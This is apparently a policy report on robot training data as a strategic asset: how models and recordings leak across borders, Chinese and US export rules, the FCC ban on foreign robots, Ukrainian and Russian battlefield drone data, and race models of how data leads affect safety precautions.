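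Executives and analysts quoted in The Business Times say American companies lead in some of the most advanced robot AI, while Chinese developers hope that manufacturing and real-world data will help them catch up. China made most of the world's humanoids in 2025 but still has weaker models in those areas, which suggests that its robots had not yet begun to improve its software. If data from working robots gives China an advantage, its models should improve faster than American ones once several thousand robots have spent a year or two at work.

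## Can a country keep its robot data from rivals?

A country can keep most of its raw robot recordings at home, because the companies that own them have commercial reasons to keep them private. It has much less control over the models trained on those recordings, which fit on a memory stick and which several leading developers give away. Data-export laws in China and the United States mainly protect personal and security-sensitive information, and hardly cover a robot's joint and force readings. The fourth of the five conditions, that the data and the models trained on it stay inside the country, therefore holds for most recordings but not for much of their value, which the models carry abroad.

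### What leaks and what stays

| Channel | What a rival gets | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Complete recordings, including the robot's commands | The larger private stock |
| Released model weights | Most of the skill the model learned | The recordings, which a new kind of model would need |
| Copying a model's behaviour | Its skill in the situations the rival tries | Its responses to rare events |
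| Joint research | Methods, and knowledge of what is worth recording | Company data, unless a partner contributes it |
| Sales abroad | A robot to study, take apart and film | The fleet's recordings, if they go back to the maker |
| Theft | Weights easily, raw recordings with difficulty | The ability to keep collecting |
| Foreign collectors and contractors | New recordings of local homes and workplaces | Existing archives and closed sites |

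Anyone who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model or adapt it. Physical Intelligence published the weights of π0.5, and Chinese teams have since built on them. The *RoboMIND 2.0* team in Beijing trained the model further on its own recordings, and Galbot paired it with GPT-6 Astra. Xiaomi has released its model, so teams in other countries can build on Chinese work too. But a downloader doesn't get the recordings a model was trained on. These become valuable again whenever someone invents a better kind of model, because their owner can train the new model on all of them, while the downloader has only the old model to learn from.

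A rival can also copy a model it cannot download. It buys the robot and logs what the cameras see and how the robot responds while it works. This produces the same kind of observation-action pairs as teleoperation, with no operator to pay. Ten robots working 16 hours a day would produce 16,000 hours in 100 days, more than twice the hours of robot recordings Xiaomi used. But the copy repeats the original's mistakes and learns only tasks the original can already do. The robot's maker can make copying harder by blocking access to its sensor logs.

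Model weights would also be easier to steal than recordings. A five-billion-parameter model like Xiaomi's takes up about 10 gigabytes. If three cameras each record compressed video at two megabits a second, 100,000 hours of recordings take up about 270 terabytes, 27,000 times as much, and someone would probably notice a transfer of that size.

Joint research teaches partners which recordings were worth making, knowledge that no archive contains. The United States limits such research partly through funding. *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, a summary by the Association of American Universities, lists a provision that restricts defence money for basic research when a participant receives support from an institution on a Pentagon list.

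Selling robots abroad can bring a country data as well as give data to rivals. Robotera, a Chinese company, may get recordings of European parcels through its partnership with DHL. Foreign companies that collect data in a country take no secrets, but they make its total stock of data less exclusive. 新智元 reports that one data vendor supplies five competing developers, and that vendor has little reason to refuse others.

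### Why Beijing gave a dataset away

One of the best-known robot training centres publishes some of its data, even though the largest training grounds are supposed to produce a strategic asset. In December 2025 the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center released RoboMIND 2.0 on ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models and data. The dataset contains about 310,000 recordings, just over 1,000 hours, of six types of two-armed robot doing 759 tasks. About 12,000 of the recordings include touch data. The centre also released 20,000 simulated recordings and the virtual copies of its scenes, which other laboratories can use to make more.

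RoboMIND had passed 20 million downloads by 2 September 2026, double the total a month earlier, according to *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. That number is a poor guide to how many people use the data, because 20 million downloads would equal about 65 complete copies if the site counts every file and each recording is a separate file.

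Xia Hualin, who directs the training base, told Zhang that the centre published the data to ease the shortage of real-world recordings and help developers train and test models. Analysts in the same article expect open datasets to lower the cost of entering the field and encourage common standards. China has around 150 humanoid makers, by the government's count, and most cannot afford to collect large datasets of their own. A public centre that serves all of them gains more from sharing basic data than from withholding it, even if foreigners download it too.

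The centre has commercial reasons as well. More than 70 percent of its capacity serves industry clients, and the free dataset lets them see what they would be buying. The six robots include the centre's own Tiangong humanoid, so laboratories that train on the data also learn to use it. The centre also gives up little by releasing 1,000 hours of data. The brokerage GF Securities estimates that a practical robot model needs at least 10 million hours.

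The centre holds back most of its data. It has delivered about thirty times as many hours to clients as it has published. AgiBot also holds back most of its data. It has released about a million recordings, according to the comparison in *RoboMIND 2.0*, while its subsidiary Maniformer has more than 200,000 hours of data from robots. Even if each released recording lasted a full minute, together they would total less than a tenth of those hours.

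It is harder to establish whether the private data is also better. *RoboMIND 2.0* uses recordings from a standardised experimental environment, and nearly a third of them show robots picking things up and putting them down. Clients who pay for private data can ask for their own tasks and settings. The most valuable recordings probably come from real workplaces, and those usually belong to the factory or the robot maker, which have little reason to publish them.

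### What the export laws cover

China's Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, requires regulators to draw up catalogues of "important data". The category covers data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. Since 1 September 2022, companies have had to pass a government security assessment before sending such data abroad. Under provisions of 22 March 2024, a company need not submit data for assessment as important unless a regulator or regional authority has told the company that the data is important or publicly listed it as such.

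Such a catalogue is unlikely to include joint angles from a mock kitchen, and the release of RoboMIND suggests that officials did not object to foreigners using them. Footage from a shipyard or a power station could easily qualify. Video of people also falls under the rules on personal information. A company that exports ordinary personal data on more than 100,000 people in a year must sign a standard contract or obtain certification, and above a million it must pass the security assessment. JD.com hopes to enlist 600,000 people to record their work, so exporting all of their footage would require at least a contract or certification.

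The American counterpart is a Justice Department rule on bulk data, in force since 8 April 2025. It prohibits or restricts deals that give China, Russia and four other countries access to large sets of Americans' sensitive personal data, such as biometric identifiers of more than 1,000 people or precise locations of more than 1,000 devices. Sensitive personal data does not include data unrelated to an individual, such as trade secrets. An American company could therefore sell a Chinese buyer a million hours of joint and force readings without breaking this rule. Selling footage from thousands of American homes is riskier because faces and voices can identify people, so a careful seller would blur or remove them first.

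Governments have already restricted physical recordings made by cars. Since October 2021, China has classed some footage of a car's surroundings, such as video showing faces and number plates, as "important data". Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla send training video out of the country, while the United States would not let Tesla train its models in China. Tesla turned to publicly available video of Chinese streets and to simulation. The restrictions made Tesla's work harder but did not keep its software out of China, and a robot maker could also use public video and simulation.

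China could extend its controls to robot data fairly quickly by adding a category to a catalogue. The Justice Department's rule is about privacy and espionage, so covering robot data would probably require a new rule with a different purpose.

### The American ban on new foreign robots

The United States has restricted foreign-made robots themselves. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that cannot receive authorisation. The entry covers humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse and delivery robots, and any other ground robot that weighs more than 4.4 pounds, senses its surroundings and connects to a network. This last category includes many robot vacuums and lawn mowers.

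Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a robot counts as domestic only if the manufacturer builds it in the United States and American components make up more than 65 percent of the cost of its parts, rising to 75 percent in 2029. Components from allies count as foreign. The manufacturer's nationality doesn't matter, so the ban also applies to American companies that build their robots abroad.

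The listing has wide exemptions. Companies can keep selling models the FCC had already authorised, including Unitree's G1, and can update their software until at least January 2029. The listing does not affect purchases by the federal government, and it excludes fixed factory arms, cars and medical robots. Drones have their own listing. A manufacturer can also ask the Department of War for a conditional approval until 1 January 2028, but it must submit a plan to move production to the United States.

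Under a separate research exemption, a company or university can still import up to 4,000 units of each new model for testing and development, according to Alden in *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*. The FCC has proposed cutting the limit to 40.

The government's stated worry about data is espionage. The FCC's fact sheet announcing the change (2026) quotes a finding that hostile actors could use data collected by robots "to surveil Americans", help foreign intelligence services or seize control of the machines. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes the incidents behind the finding. A flaw discovered in early 2026 gave outsiders access to thousands of home robots, including live cameras and maps of the rooms. An exploit from September 2025 let an attacker take over a robot and scan for others nearby. Two researchers also found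 an apparent backdoor in Unitree's Go1 robot dog, according to Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026).

The fact sheet does not mention training data, but Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the ban, argues that open access would entrench Unitree's developer tools, spare parts and "data advantage". He rejects the milder option of requiring robot data to stay in the United States, because a manufacturer could still withhold updates or take control of a robot remotely.

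On 28 October 2026, President Trump signed a proclamation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows import restrictions on national security grounds. It adopts a finding that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). It imposes no tariffs yet. Officials must negotiate with trading partners and report within 180 days, by late April 2027, after which the president may turn to tariffs, quotas or fees. These could cover the fixed arms that the FCC left out. Many laboratories record data on such arms, including the German-made Franka, so a tariff on them would raise the cost of American data collection.

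The other measure, Section 163 of the annual defence bill that the House passed on 22 July, would stop the Pentagon from procuring humanoids produced by foreign adversaries, including China. Cleary Trade Watch, in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), expects little practical effect because other rules already restrict such purchases. By mid-October the Senate's version of the bill had cleared only its committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

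The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes a separate bill that deals with data more directly (FDD, 2026). It would bar federal money for ground robots from firms under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, but would exempt counterterrorism or counterintelligence robots modified to stop them sending data to the manufacturer.

### Who learns less because of the ban?

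The ban protects little American data for now. Chinese humanoids in the United States work almost solely in entertainment and research, according to Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms*. A robot dancing at a trade fair records little that would help another robot work in a warehouse. Models already on the market can also stay and keep their network connections. Robotics adviser Robert Little said in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026) that researchers had found some Unitree models sending data to servers in China without their owners' knowledge.

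The protection would matter more later, because cheap Chinese robots in American homes and warehouses could collect the varied data that Chinese training grounds lack. The ban reserves those places for other makers, but this helps American developers only if American robots are used there instead. In 2025 Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids, while Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer, according to Omdia figures in Fortune's *China's robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025* (2026). An analyst quoted in the article does not expect the ban to slow China's humanoid development much, because Chinese makers have a large home market and can export elsewhere.

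Cheap Chinese robots have also been adding to American data. The Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, reviewed 31 research papers led by American universities that used humanoids or robot dogs. Unitree made the robots in 28 of them, according to KrASIA's *US robot curbs lay bare industry's dependence on Chinese parts*. A laboratory that buys a Unitree robot keeps the data it records with the robot.

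The research allowance limits the damage more than some critics acknowledge. Even the proposed cap of 40 units would let one company equip a site as large as the training ground in Cixi. Startups are worse off because they can develop software on a new foreign robot but cannot sell the two together. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Demaitre that the ban could slow American work in the near term by cutting off cheap robots before comparable Western ones exist. Alden replies that nobody will invest in an "American Unitree" while the Chinese one can undercut it.

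Both are probably right, over different periods. Until an American manufacturer offers a cheap, open humanoid, American developers will lose more learning because of the ban than Chinese developers will.

### Chips, software and motors

A country that kept all its recordings at home would still need the tools to turn them into working robots, and China lacks some of those tools. Most of its major robot companies use NVIDIA products in some way, according to MERICS. Unitree trains its robots in NVIDIA's simulator, and five Chinese makers, including UBTech and AgiBot, were among the first to receive NVIDIA's newest onboard computer for robots.

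The chips inside robots and the chips that train models face different export controls. A robot's on-board computer has too little memory bandwidth to train large models, and such computers have not been the main target of US controls. MERICS warns that this may change as these computers become more powerful. Training relies on data-centre chips, which the US restricts. Chinese developers have got round the restrictions by renting computing power abroad, which a US rule has targeted since 19 November 2026. Operators that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies now need a licence for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

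Access to chips matters most for plans that depend on scale, such as JD.com's, which would produce about five hundred times as much video as NVIDIA used for *EgoScale*. If Chinese companies cannot get enough chips, much of that footage may go unused while American companies train on smaller collections.

The United States has the opposite weakness. A Chinese research group's ranking, cited by MERICS, gives American companies an A for computing and data processing but gives the United States a C for robot components, behind Japan with an A and China and Europe with a B. Actuators, the motorised joints that move a robot, make up 40 to 60 percent of a humanoid's hardware cost, according to a Gavekal Technologies analysis reported by KrASIA. A manufacturer that imports all its actuators therefore fails the FCC's test, which limits foreign parts to less than 35 percent, even if every other component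 is American.

Changing suppliers would not end the dependence on China. Stieler says that China does more than 90 percent of the world's refining of magnet rare earths and makes more than 90 percent of the permanent magnets that robot motors need. Beijing could restrict exports of both in response to American measures.

Chips and motors are harder to copy than data, and each side is trying to replace what it imports. MERICS expects that Chinese companies may eventually make the precision parts they now buy from Germany and Japan. The American record is less encouraging. Washington has restricted Chinese drones for years, but Stieler points out that the United States still has no competitive mass-market maker of consumer drones. Skydio, an American manufacturer, left the consumer market in 2023.

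## Is battlefield data a different case?

Battlefield data is harder to replace than factory data, because countries at peace can't easily produce recordings like those from a large drone war. But it goes out of date faster as warfare changes. Ukraine, the best-documented case, has millions of hours of drone footage and lets firms and allies train AI models on some of its data without copying it. Russia has its own archive. Far less is public about China, which last fought a major war in 1979.

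### What an exercise leaves out

A company can collect data on folding shirts by paying people to fold them, but an army can't collect combat data this way because it can't hire a real enemy. In an exercise, the opposing troops usually belong to the same army and obey safety rules. Simulation is also difficult. Cloth is hard to simulate because of its physics, while a combat simulator depends on someone guessing what the enemy will try next.

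*Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that neither exercises nor simulation can match the unpredictability of a live battlefield. MIT Technology Review's *戦場映像がAI訓練に、ウクライナ戦争が生んだ「新たな金脈」* adds that battlefields produce many exceptional situations that are hard to recreate under controlled conditions. Variety improves models far more than repetition does, so the best hours of combat footage may each be worth many hours from a mock factory, though much of the remaining footage probably shows empty fields.

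Few states have such recordings. The United States and Israel have combat data, but Steckler and Winter-Levy say most of it comes from overhead surveillance and operations against much weaker opponents. US warships produce about 150 terabytes of sensor data a day, but the chief technology officer of the Navy's surface forces says they capture "minuscule percentages" of it. This supports CSET's argument that data is an advantage only once someone has stored and labelled it.

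Secrecy protects combat data too. Both armies in Ukraine post strike videos online, but units choose which clips to publish, and a clip does not include the pilot's commands.

### Five million labelled frames

A remotely piloted drone produces the same kind of record as a teleoperated robot arm. According to MIT Technology Review, each flight captures images, video and the operator's control inputs. Ukraine's army therefore produces data similar to a robot training ground's as a by-product of fighting.

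The reported totals for battlefield data are large but imprecise. OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI* reports "millions of hours of drone footage" as of January 2026, along with systematic combat statistics. The title of Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* gives the scale of collection. By comparison, the largest robot datasets that companies report contain around one million hours.

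Only a small part of the footage has labels. Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian defence ministry's platform for training AI, holds five million labelled frames, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most come from DELTA, the digital system that Ukrainian forces use to manage the battle. The labels cover tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Steckler and Winter-Levy report that operators with combat experience add them.

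The five million frames come from a very large number of flights. If there were 50,000 flights, each would have supplied about 100 images. That would give far more variety than the same number of frames filmed continuously in one place, which would take only 46 hours at 30 frames a second.

These labels teach a model to recognise objects, not to fly. The best-documented result is a detection system inside DELTA. In 2024 it found 12,000 enemy vehicles and other pieces of equipment a week, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. It now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, the ministry says, detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. Models trained on the same frames also help drones steer themselves during the last part of a flight, or search an area a commander has assigned.

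A separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, runs on software from the American company Palantir and serves Ukrainian developers. Their projects include guidance, navigation without GPS, intelligence processing and detection of concealed equipment, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

### What the success rates measure

Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports that AI raised the strike accuracy of first-person-view drones, which pilots steer using an onboard camera, from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. That would cut the miss rate by at least 60 percent.

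It is unclear how much of that improvement depends on a large archive. Ordinary drones often miss because jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) describes this weakness through a volunteer's account of the front. A drone that can finish its flight without the link avoids the problem, and a model trained on a modest amount of footage might be enough for that. Neither Kirichenko's figures nor the ministry's compare models trained on different amounts of data, as Xiaomi's experiment did for household robots.

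The 70 percent detection rate is also incomplete without the number of false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100 objects on film is a real target and the system wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 objects, it would find 70 of the 100 real targets and raise 495 false alarms, so only about one alert in eight would be correct. The ministry doesn't publish the number of false alarms, which matters a great deal for civilians and for any system that acts without a person checking.

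Use of AI drones has grown quickly. The Institute for the Study of War, quoted in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, once judged that neither side was using them at scale. By July 2026, Trench Art described widespread attacks by autonomous drones on Russian supply lines. In October, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year.

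An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits Ukraine's recent gains more to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery than to the drones themselves. A rival that obtained Ukraine's battlefield footage would not gain that skill along with it.

### Footage that goes out of date

Battlefield data differs from data on handling parcels because an enemy tries to defeat the model by hiding equipment, altering its appearance, jamming signals and buying new machines. The better a model works, the more reason the enemy has to do this, so the model's success makes its training data go out of date. Drone designs in Ukraine reportedly change every six weeks, according to C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact*.

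A simple model shows what ageing does to a lead. Suppose a country collects c hours of footage a year, and each hour loses half its value every h years. After t years of collecting, its useful stock is

useful hours = c × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

If h is six months, the stock can't exceed about nine months' worth of new footage, however long the war lasts. The table compares a leader that has collected footage for four years with a rival that has collected at the same rate for one year.

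| Footage loses half its value | Rival's useful stock as a share of the leader's | Share of the leader's stock left two years after it stops collecting |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 25% | 100% |
| Every two years | 39% | 50% |
| Every six months | 75% | 6% |

These half-lives are only illustrations, and different parts of the data probably age at different speeds. A tank looks much the same from above for decades, but a pattern of jamming may last only weeks. Old footage could therefore stay useful for pretraining long after it is too old for post-training.

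Battlefield data is also less useful far from where it was collected. Recordings of armoured vehicles in Ukrainian fields would teach a model little about ships in the Pacific. The data is more useful where the same machines appear, as with the Iranian-designed Shahed drones that Russia launches at Ukraine and Iran has fired at Gulf states. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that Ukraine sent anti-drone specialists to four Middle Eastern countries that had asked for help against Shaheds.

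### Access without copies

In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, called the country's battlefield data one of its "cards" in negotiations. In March the government opened the data to allies. Companies apply for a licence, and the ministry rejects those that have owners or managers with Russian ties, have businesses in Russia, or are under sanctions.

Licensed developers send their code to a secure platform, where the training on the footage takes place, and "cannot copy or extract the data itself", an official explains in United24 Media's *How Ukraine's exclusive war data trains AI*.

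Britain became the first foreign government to gain access to Avengers Labs, under an agreement signed on 24 August 2026. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, according to Livingstone's (2026) *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the release of data to protect its soldiers. In return, Britain has promised support from its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain is considering using the data for decision support and target identification.

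Steckler and Winter-Levy think these terms protect Ukraine's bargaining power, because a partner that leaves loses the supply of new data its models need. The faster the data ages, the more a continuing supply is worth compared with an old archive. But the supply stops when the fighting does, and Ukraine's advantage would then start to shrink just as it needed help to rebuild.

Ukraine's control also has gaps. Companies presumably keep the models they train, since access would otherwise be of little use to them, and those models retain much of what they learned from the footage. Separately, Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence will train targeting models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026) notes that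 public releases on the Palantir arrangement do not specify data rights or commercial terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Palantir gains anything from the data beyond its fee.

### Russia's archive

Russia announced a similar service on 12 October 2026. It gives developers processed video of combat flights by several types of drone, and more than 40 organisations had joined at launch. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that the defence ministry wrote a single labelling standard and that developers upload their results to the service, which checks that they are complete and in the right format. Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, reports in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) that the data is encrypted.

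The archive's size is not public. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta describes it as video of successful drone use. If that is accurate, developers get few examples of failure, and such examples helped robots improve in the laundry and espresso experiments.

Russia was already using AI-guided drones before the service opened. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed Shahed with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. That October, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a drone that selects its own targets.

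Ukraine's data therefore gives it an advantage over countries that have not fought such a war, but a much smaller one over Russia. Each side films the other's equipment, which is what it most needs to recognise. Russia's footage would also interest any state that expects to face Western weapons, since Ukraine uses many of them. It is not publicly known whether Russia has shared this footage with China.

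### China's exercises and simulators

The Chinese military's last major war was its invasion of Vietnam in 1979, followed by border clashes in the 1980s. Chinese military writers use the term "peace disease" for the complacency that comes from decades without war. To counter it, the army keeps a professional opposing force at its Zhurihe training base in Inner Mongolia. In a 2014 series of exercises, that force beat six of the seven brigades sent against it. Such exercises can produce labelled recordings of vehicles, terrain and radio conditions, but the opponents are Chinese soldiers imitating foreign ones.

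Simulation has the same limit. In 2021 the state-run Global Times reported that an AI opponent had beaten experienced air force pilots in simulated dogfights and improved by learning from each engagement. But it was learning from Chinese pilots, and American or Taiwanese pilots may fly differently.

China can also learn from other countries' wars. Reuters reported in April 2025, citing a former Western intelligence official, that Chinese officers had visited the area behind Russia's lines to draw tactical lessons. A month later, Pakistan flew Chinese-made J-10C fighters in its conflict with India. Such lessons and feedback from arms sales could show Chinese developers what to simulate, though they are not equivalent to millions of hours of recordings. The Chinese military does not publish the size of its archives or the performance of its models, so any estimate of its position is mostly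 inference.

### From the warehouse to the front

Civilian robot data should help armies most where military work resembles civilian work. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots already unload trailers for retailers, and unloading one at a supply depot is much the same job. Software for driving trucks on ordinary roads should transfer well too.

Civilian data should help less near the fighting. Ukraine now uses ground robots for dangerous missions (Kakissis, 2026, *In the Ukraine war, new ground-based drones are playing a key role*) and, according to Tucker (2026) in *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, combines them with aerial drones to retake territory. These robots cross mud and rubble, often without reliable GPS or radio, whereas Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps of streets that rarely change. Civilian recordings could still provide the broad pretraining, with a smaller amount of military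 data added, following the pattern in household robots. There are few published tests of this approach on military machines.

Transfer in the other direction has begun on a small scale. One British pilot project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders at a military base, and the government suggests later uses at airports, prisons and railways. The government's announcement gives no performance figures.

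China's official policy of military-civil fusion is to draw on civilian technology for defence. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. Long-established state defence groups still led, but private firms and civilian universities also won contracts repeatedly. Robots have also moved from civilian to military use. During a 2024 exercise with Cambodia, Chinese state television showed a robot dog carrying a rifle. Unitree, China's best-known maker of robot dogs, had signed a pledge in 2022 not to weaponise its products.

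Contracts and parades show that the Chinese military buys civilian technology, but not that it trains AI on civilian recordings. The state could probably obtain these recordings, since it funds most of the training grounds and a 2017 law requires organisations to support intelligence work. But recordings of robots sorting parcels and opening microwave doors would be of little use in combat. The military probably benefits more from the civilian industry's factories, cheap parts and engineers than from civilian data.

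## Would a lasting data lead make countries race harder?

A lasting data lead would probably make countries race harder while they are still competing for it, and less hard once one of them is clearly far ahead. Robot data fits neither situation well, because in a fast-growing field a fourfold lead is only about a year's head start, and published totals are too unreliable to show who is ahead. Governments are therefore likely to act on what they believe about a rival's data.

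Economists who study technology races worry more about competitors skipping precautions to finish sooner than about how much they spend. A government that rushes unreliable robots into hospitals or armies endangers people, which is worse than wasting money on too many training grounds.

### A race between two teams

Most later work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They had the first powerful AI in mind, but the model suits any race with a large reward for finishing first. It makes five assumptions:

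- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of care s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- Care slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's technology works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely.

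The number e is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If both teams know each other's capability, the leader's care is

leader's care = gap in capability / e

up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the laggard's is 0.5 and e is 0.8. The leader chooses care of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.4. To beat that score, the laggard would have to cut its care below 0.1, and its technology would then work less than 10 percent of the time. If it lets the leader win, it has a 50 percent chance of a payoff of 0.2, which is worth 0.1, so it gains nothing by cutting its care that far. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would overtake it. The race ends in disaster half the time.

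When µ is 3, the two teams' capabilities differ by 1 on average, so skill usually decides the race. When µ is 0.3, the average gap is 0.1, and a team can gain far more by dropping precautions than it could ever gain from skill. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with e at 0.8.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, capability barely matters (µ = 0.3) | Chance of disaster, capability decides (µ = 3) |
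|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 81% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 89% | 12% |
| Both capabilities | 88% | 24% |

These percentages are useful for comparison but not as forecasts, because in the model a team that takes no precautions always causes a disaster. When teams know more, the race often becomes more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions.

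The evidence on scaling suggests that robot data is closer to the kind that makes racing dangerous. If each extra hour of data helps less than the one before, countries with very different amounts of data end up with similar robots, and a small cut in precautions could decide who sells first. Whether they would take that risk depends on how much they would lose by coming second.

The model also assumes that a disaster would harm both countries equally. When a factory robot injures someone, most of the harm falls on the people nearby and on the maker's reputation, which gives the maker a reason for care that the model leaves out. The assumption fits military robots better, because a malfunction could start or widen a war.

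### Three kinds of data lead

**A durable lead that everyone can see** gives the leader the most room for care, provided the lead is large. With e at 0.8, a gap of 0.8 or more allows full precautions, but a gap of 0.1 allows care of only 0.125, however long the gap lasts. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a laggard that is far behind or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, but a hostile laggard that is closer behind cuts corners on safety for a chance at the lead. The shared risk falls if that closer laggard catches up.

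A durable lead is most likely to make countries rush before any of them has it, because the prospect makes winning worth more and losing worse. If two countries are 0.1 apart, raising e from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the leader's care from 0.5 to 0.125. Any government that accepts An's argument that the first mover's advantage grows ever harder to replicate could rush for this reason.

A lead that erodes within a year or two gives the leader a reason to deploy early. If the gap starts at 0.4 and halves every year while e stays at 0.8, the leader's care would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 after one year and 0.125 after two. But a temporary lead is also a smaller prize, and if e halves along with the gap, care stays at 0.5. The leader's haste therefore depends on whether it can turn a brief advantage into a permanent one, for example by signing customers to long contracts or winning a war. The laggard has less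 reason to gamble than it would behind a durable lead, because it can catch up by waiting.

**A lead that nobody can measure.** A country that knows only its own capability x chooses

care = x / (e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. With e at 0.8, a country with a capability of 0.9 chooses care of 0.5, and one at 0.45 chooses 0.25, wherever the rival really stands. The countries that think themselves weak therefore take the most risk.

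It is less clear whether they would be safer if they could see each other's position. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. If k is a country's capability minus its care, its chance of beating a rival with k′ is

chance of winning = e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′))

The variable m measures decisiveness, or how reliably a lead produces a win. A lead of 0.4 wins about 60 percent of the time when m is 1 and 98 percent when m is 10. In the plotted case, open information is safer than secrecy until m reaches about 6, when a lead of 0.4 wins 92 percent of the time. Above that, secrecy is safer because two countries that learn they are close compete too fiercely.

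Robot data is probably well below that level, because a fourfold lead in hours gives a modest lead in success rates, and buyers also care about price, repairs and delivery. If so, trustworthy figures on each side's data would make the competition calmer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous when safety depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Each side then controls only part of the total risk, so it has less reason to take precautions. This applies to robotics, since several countries will deploy robots no matter who leads.

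Secrecy also makes it harder to agree to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. Beyond a certain level of technology, each firm would rather stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that its rival has stopped, both stop by a predictable point. If each finds out only after a long delay, or has little trust that its rival is rational, they may never stop. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China. A government could check whether a rival had closed a training ground, but it would struggle to check whether the rival's workers had stopped wearing cameras. In the model, the danger comes from developing the technology, so the model fits highly capable general AI better than robots that sort parcels.

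### Racing on a false belief

A false belief that a rival is ahead can drive a race, as it did with intercontinental missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", while the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. When it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

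Khrushchev claimed that the Americans were far behind, hoping they would give up. They could not check the claim, so they sped up instead. Accurate information can also make a country speed up. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and the country launched its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

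Claims about robot data are almost as hard to check as claims about Soviet missiles were. JD.com's figure of 10 million hours is a target, and one company that bought a million hours of data found only 10 to 20 percent of it usable. A rival that assumed the whole million was usable would overestimate the amount of usable data five- to tenfold. If data doubles every six months, that rival would think it was 14 to 20 months further behind than it was.

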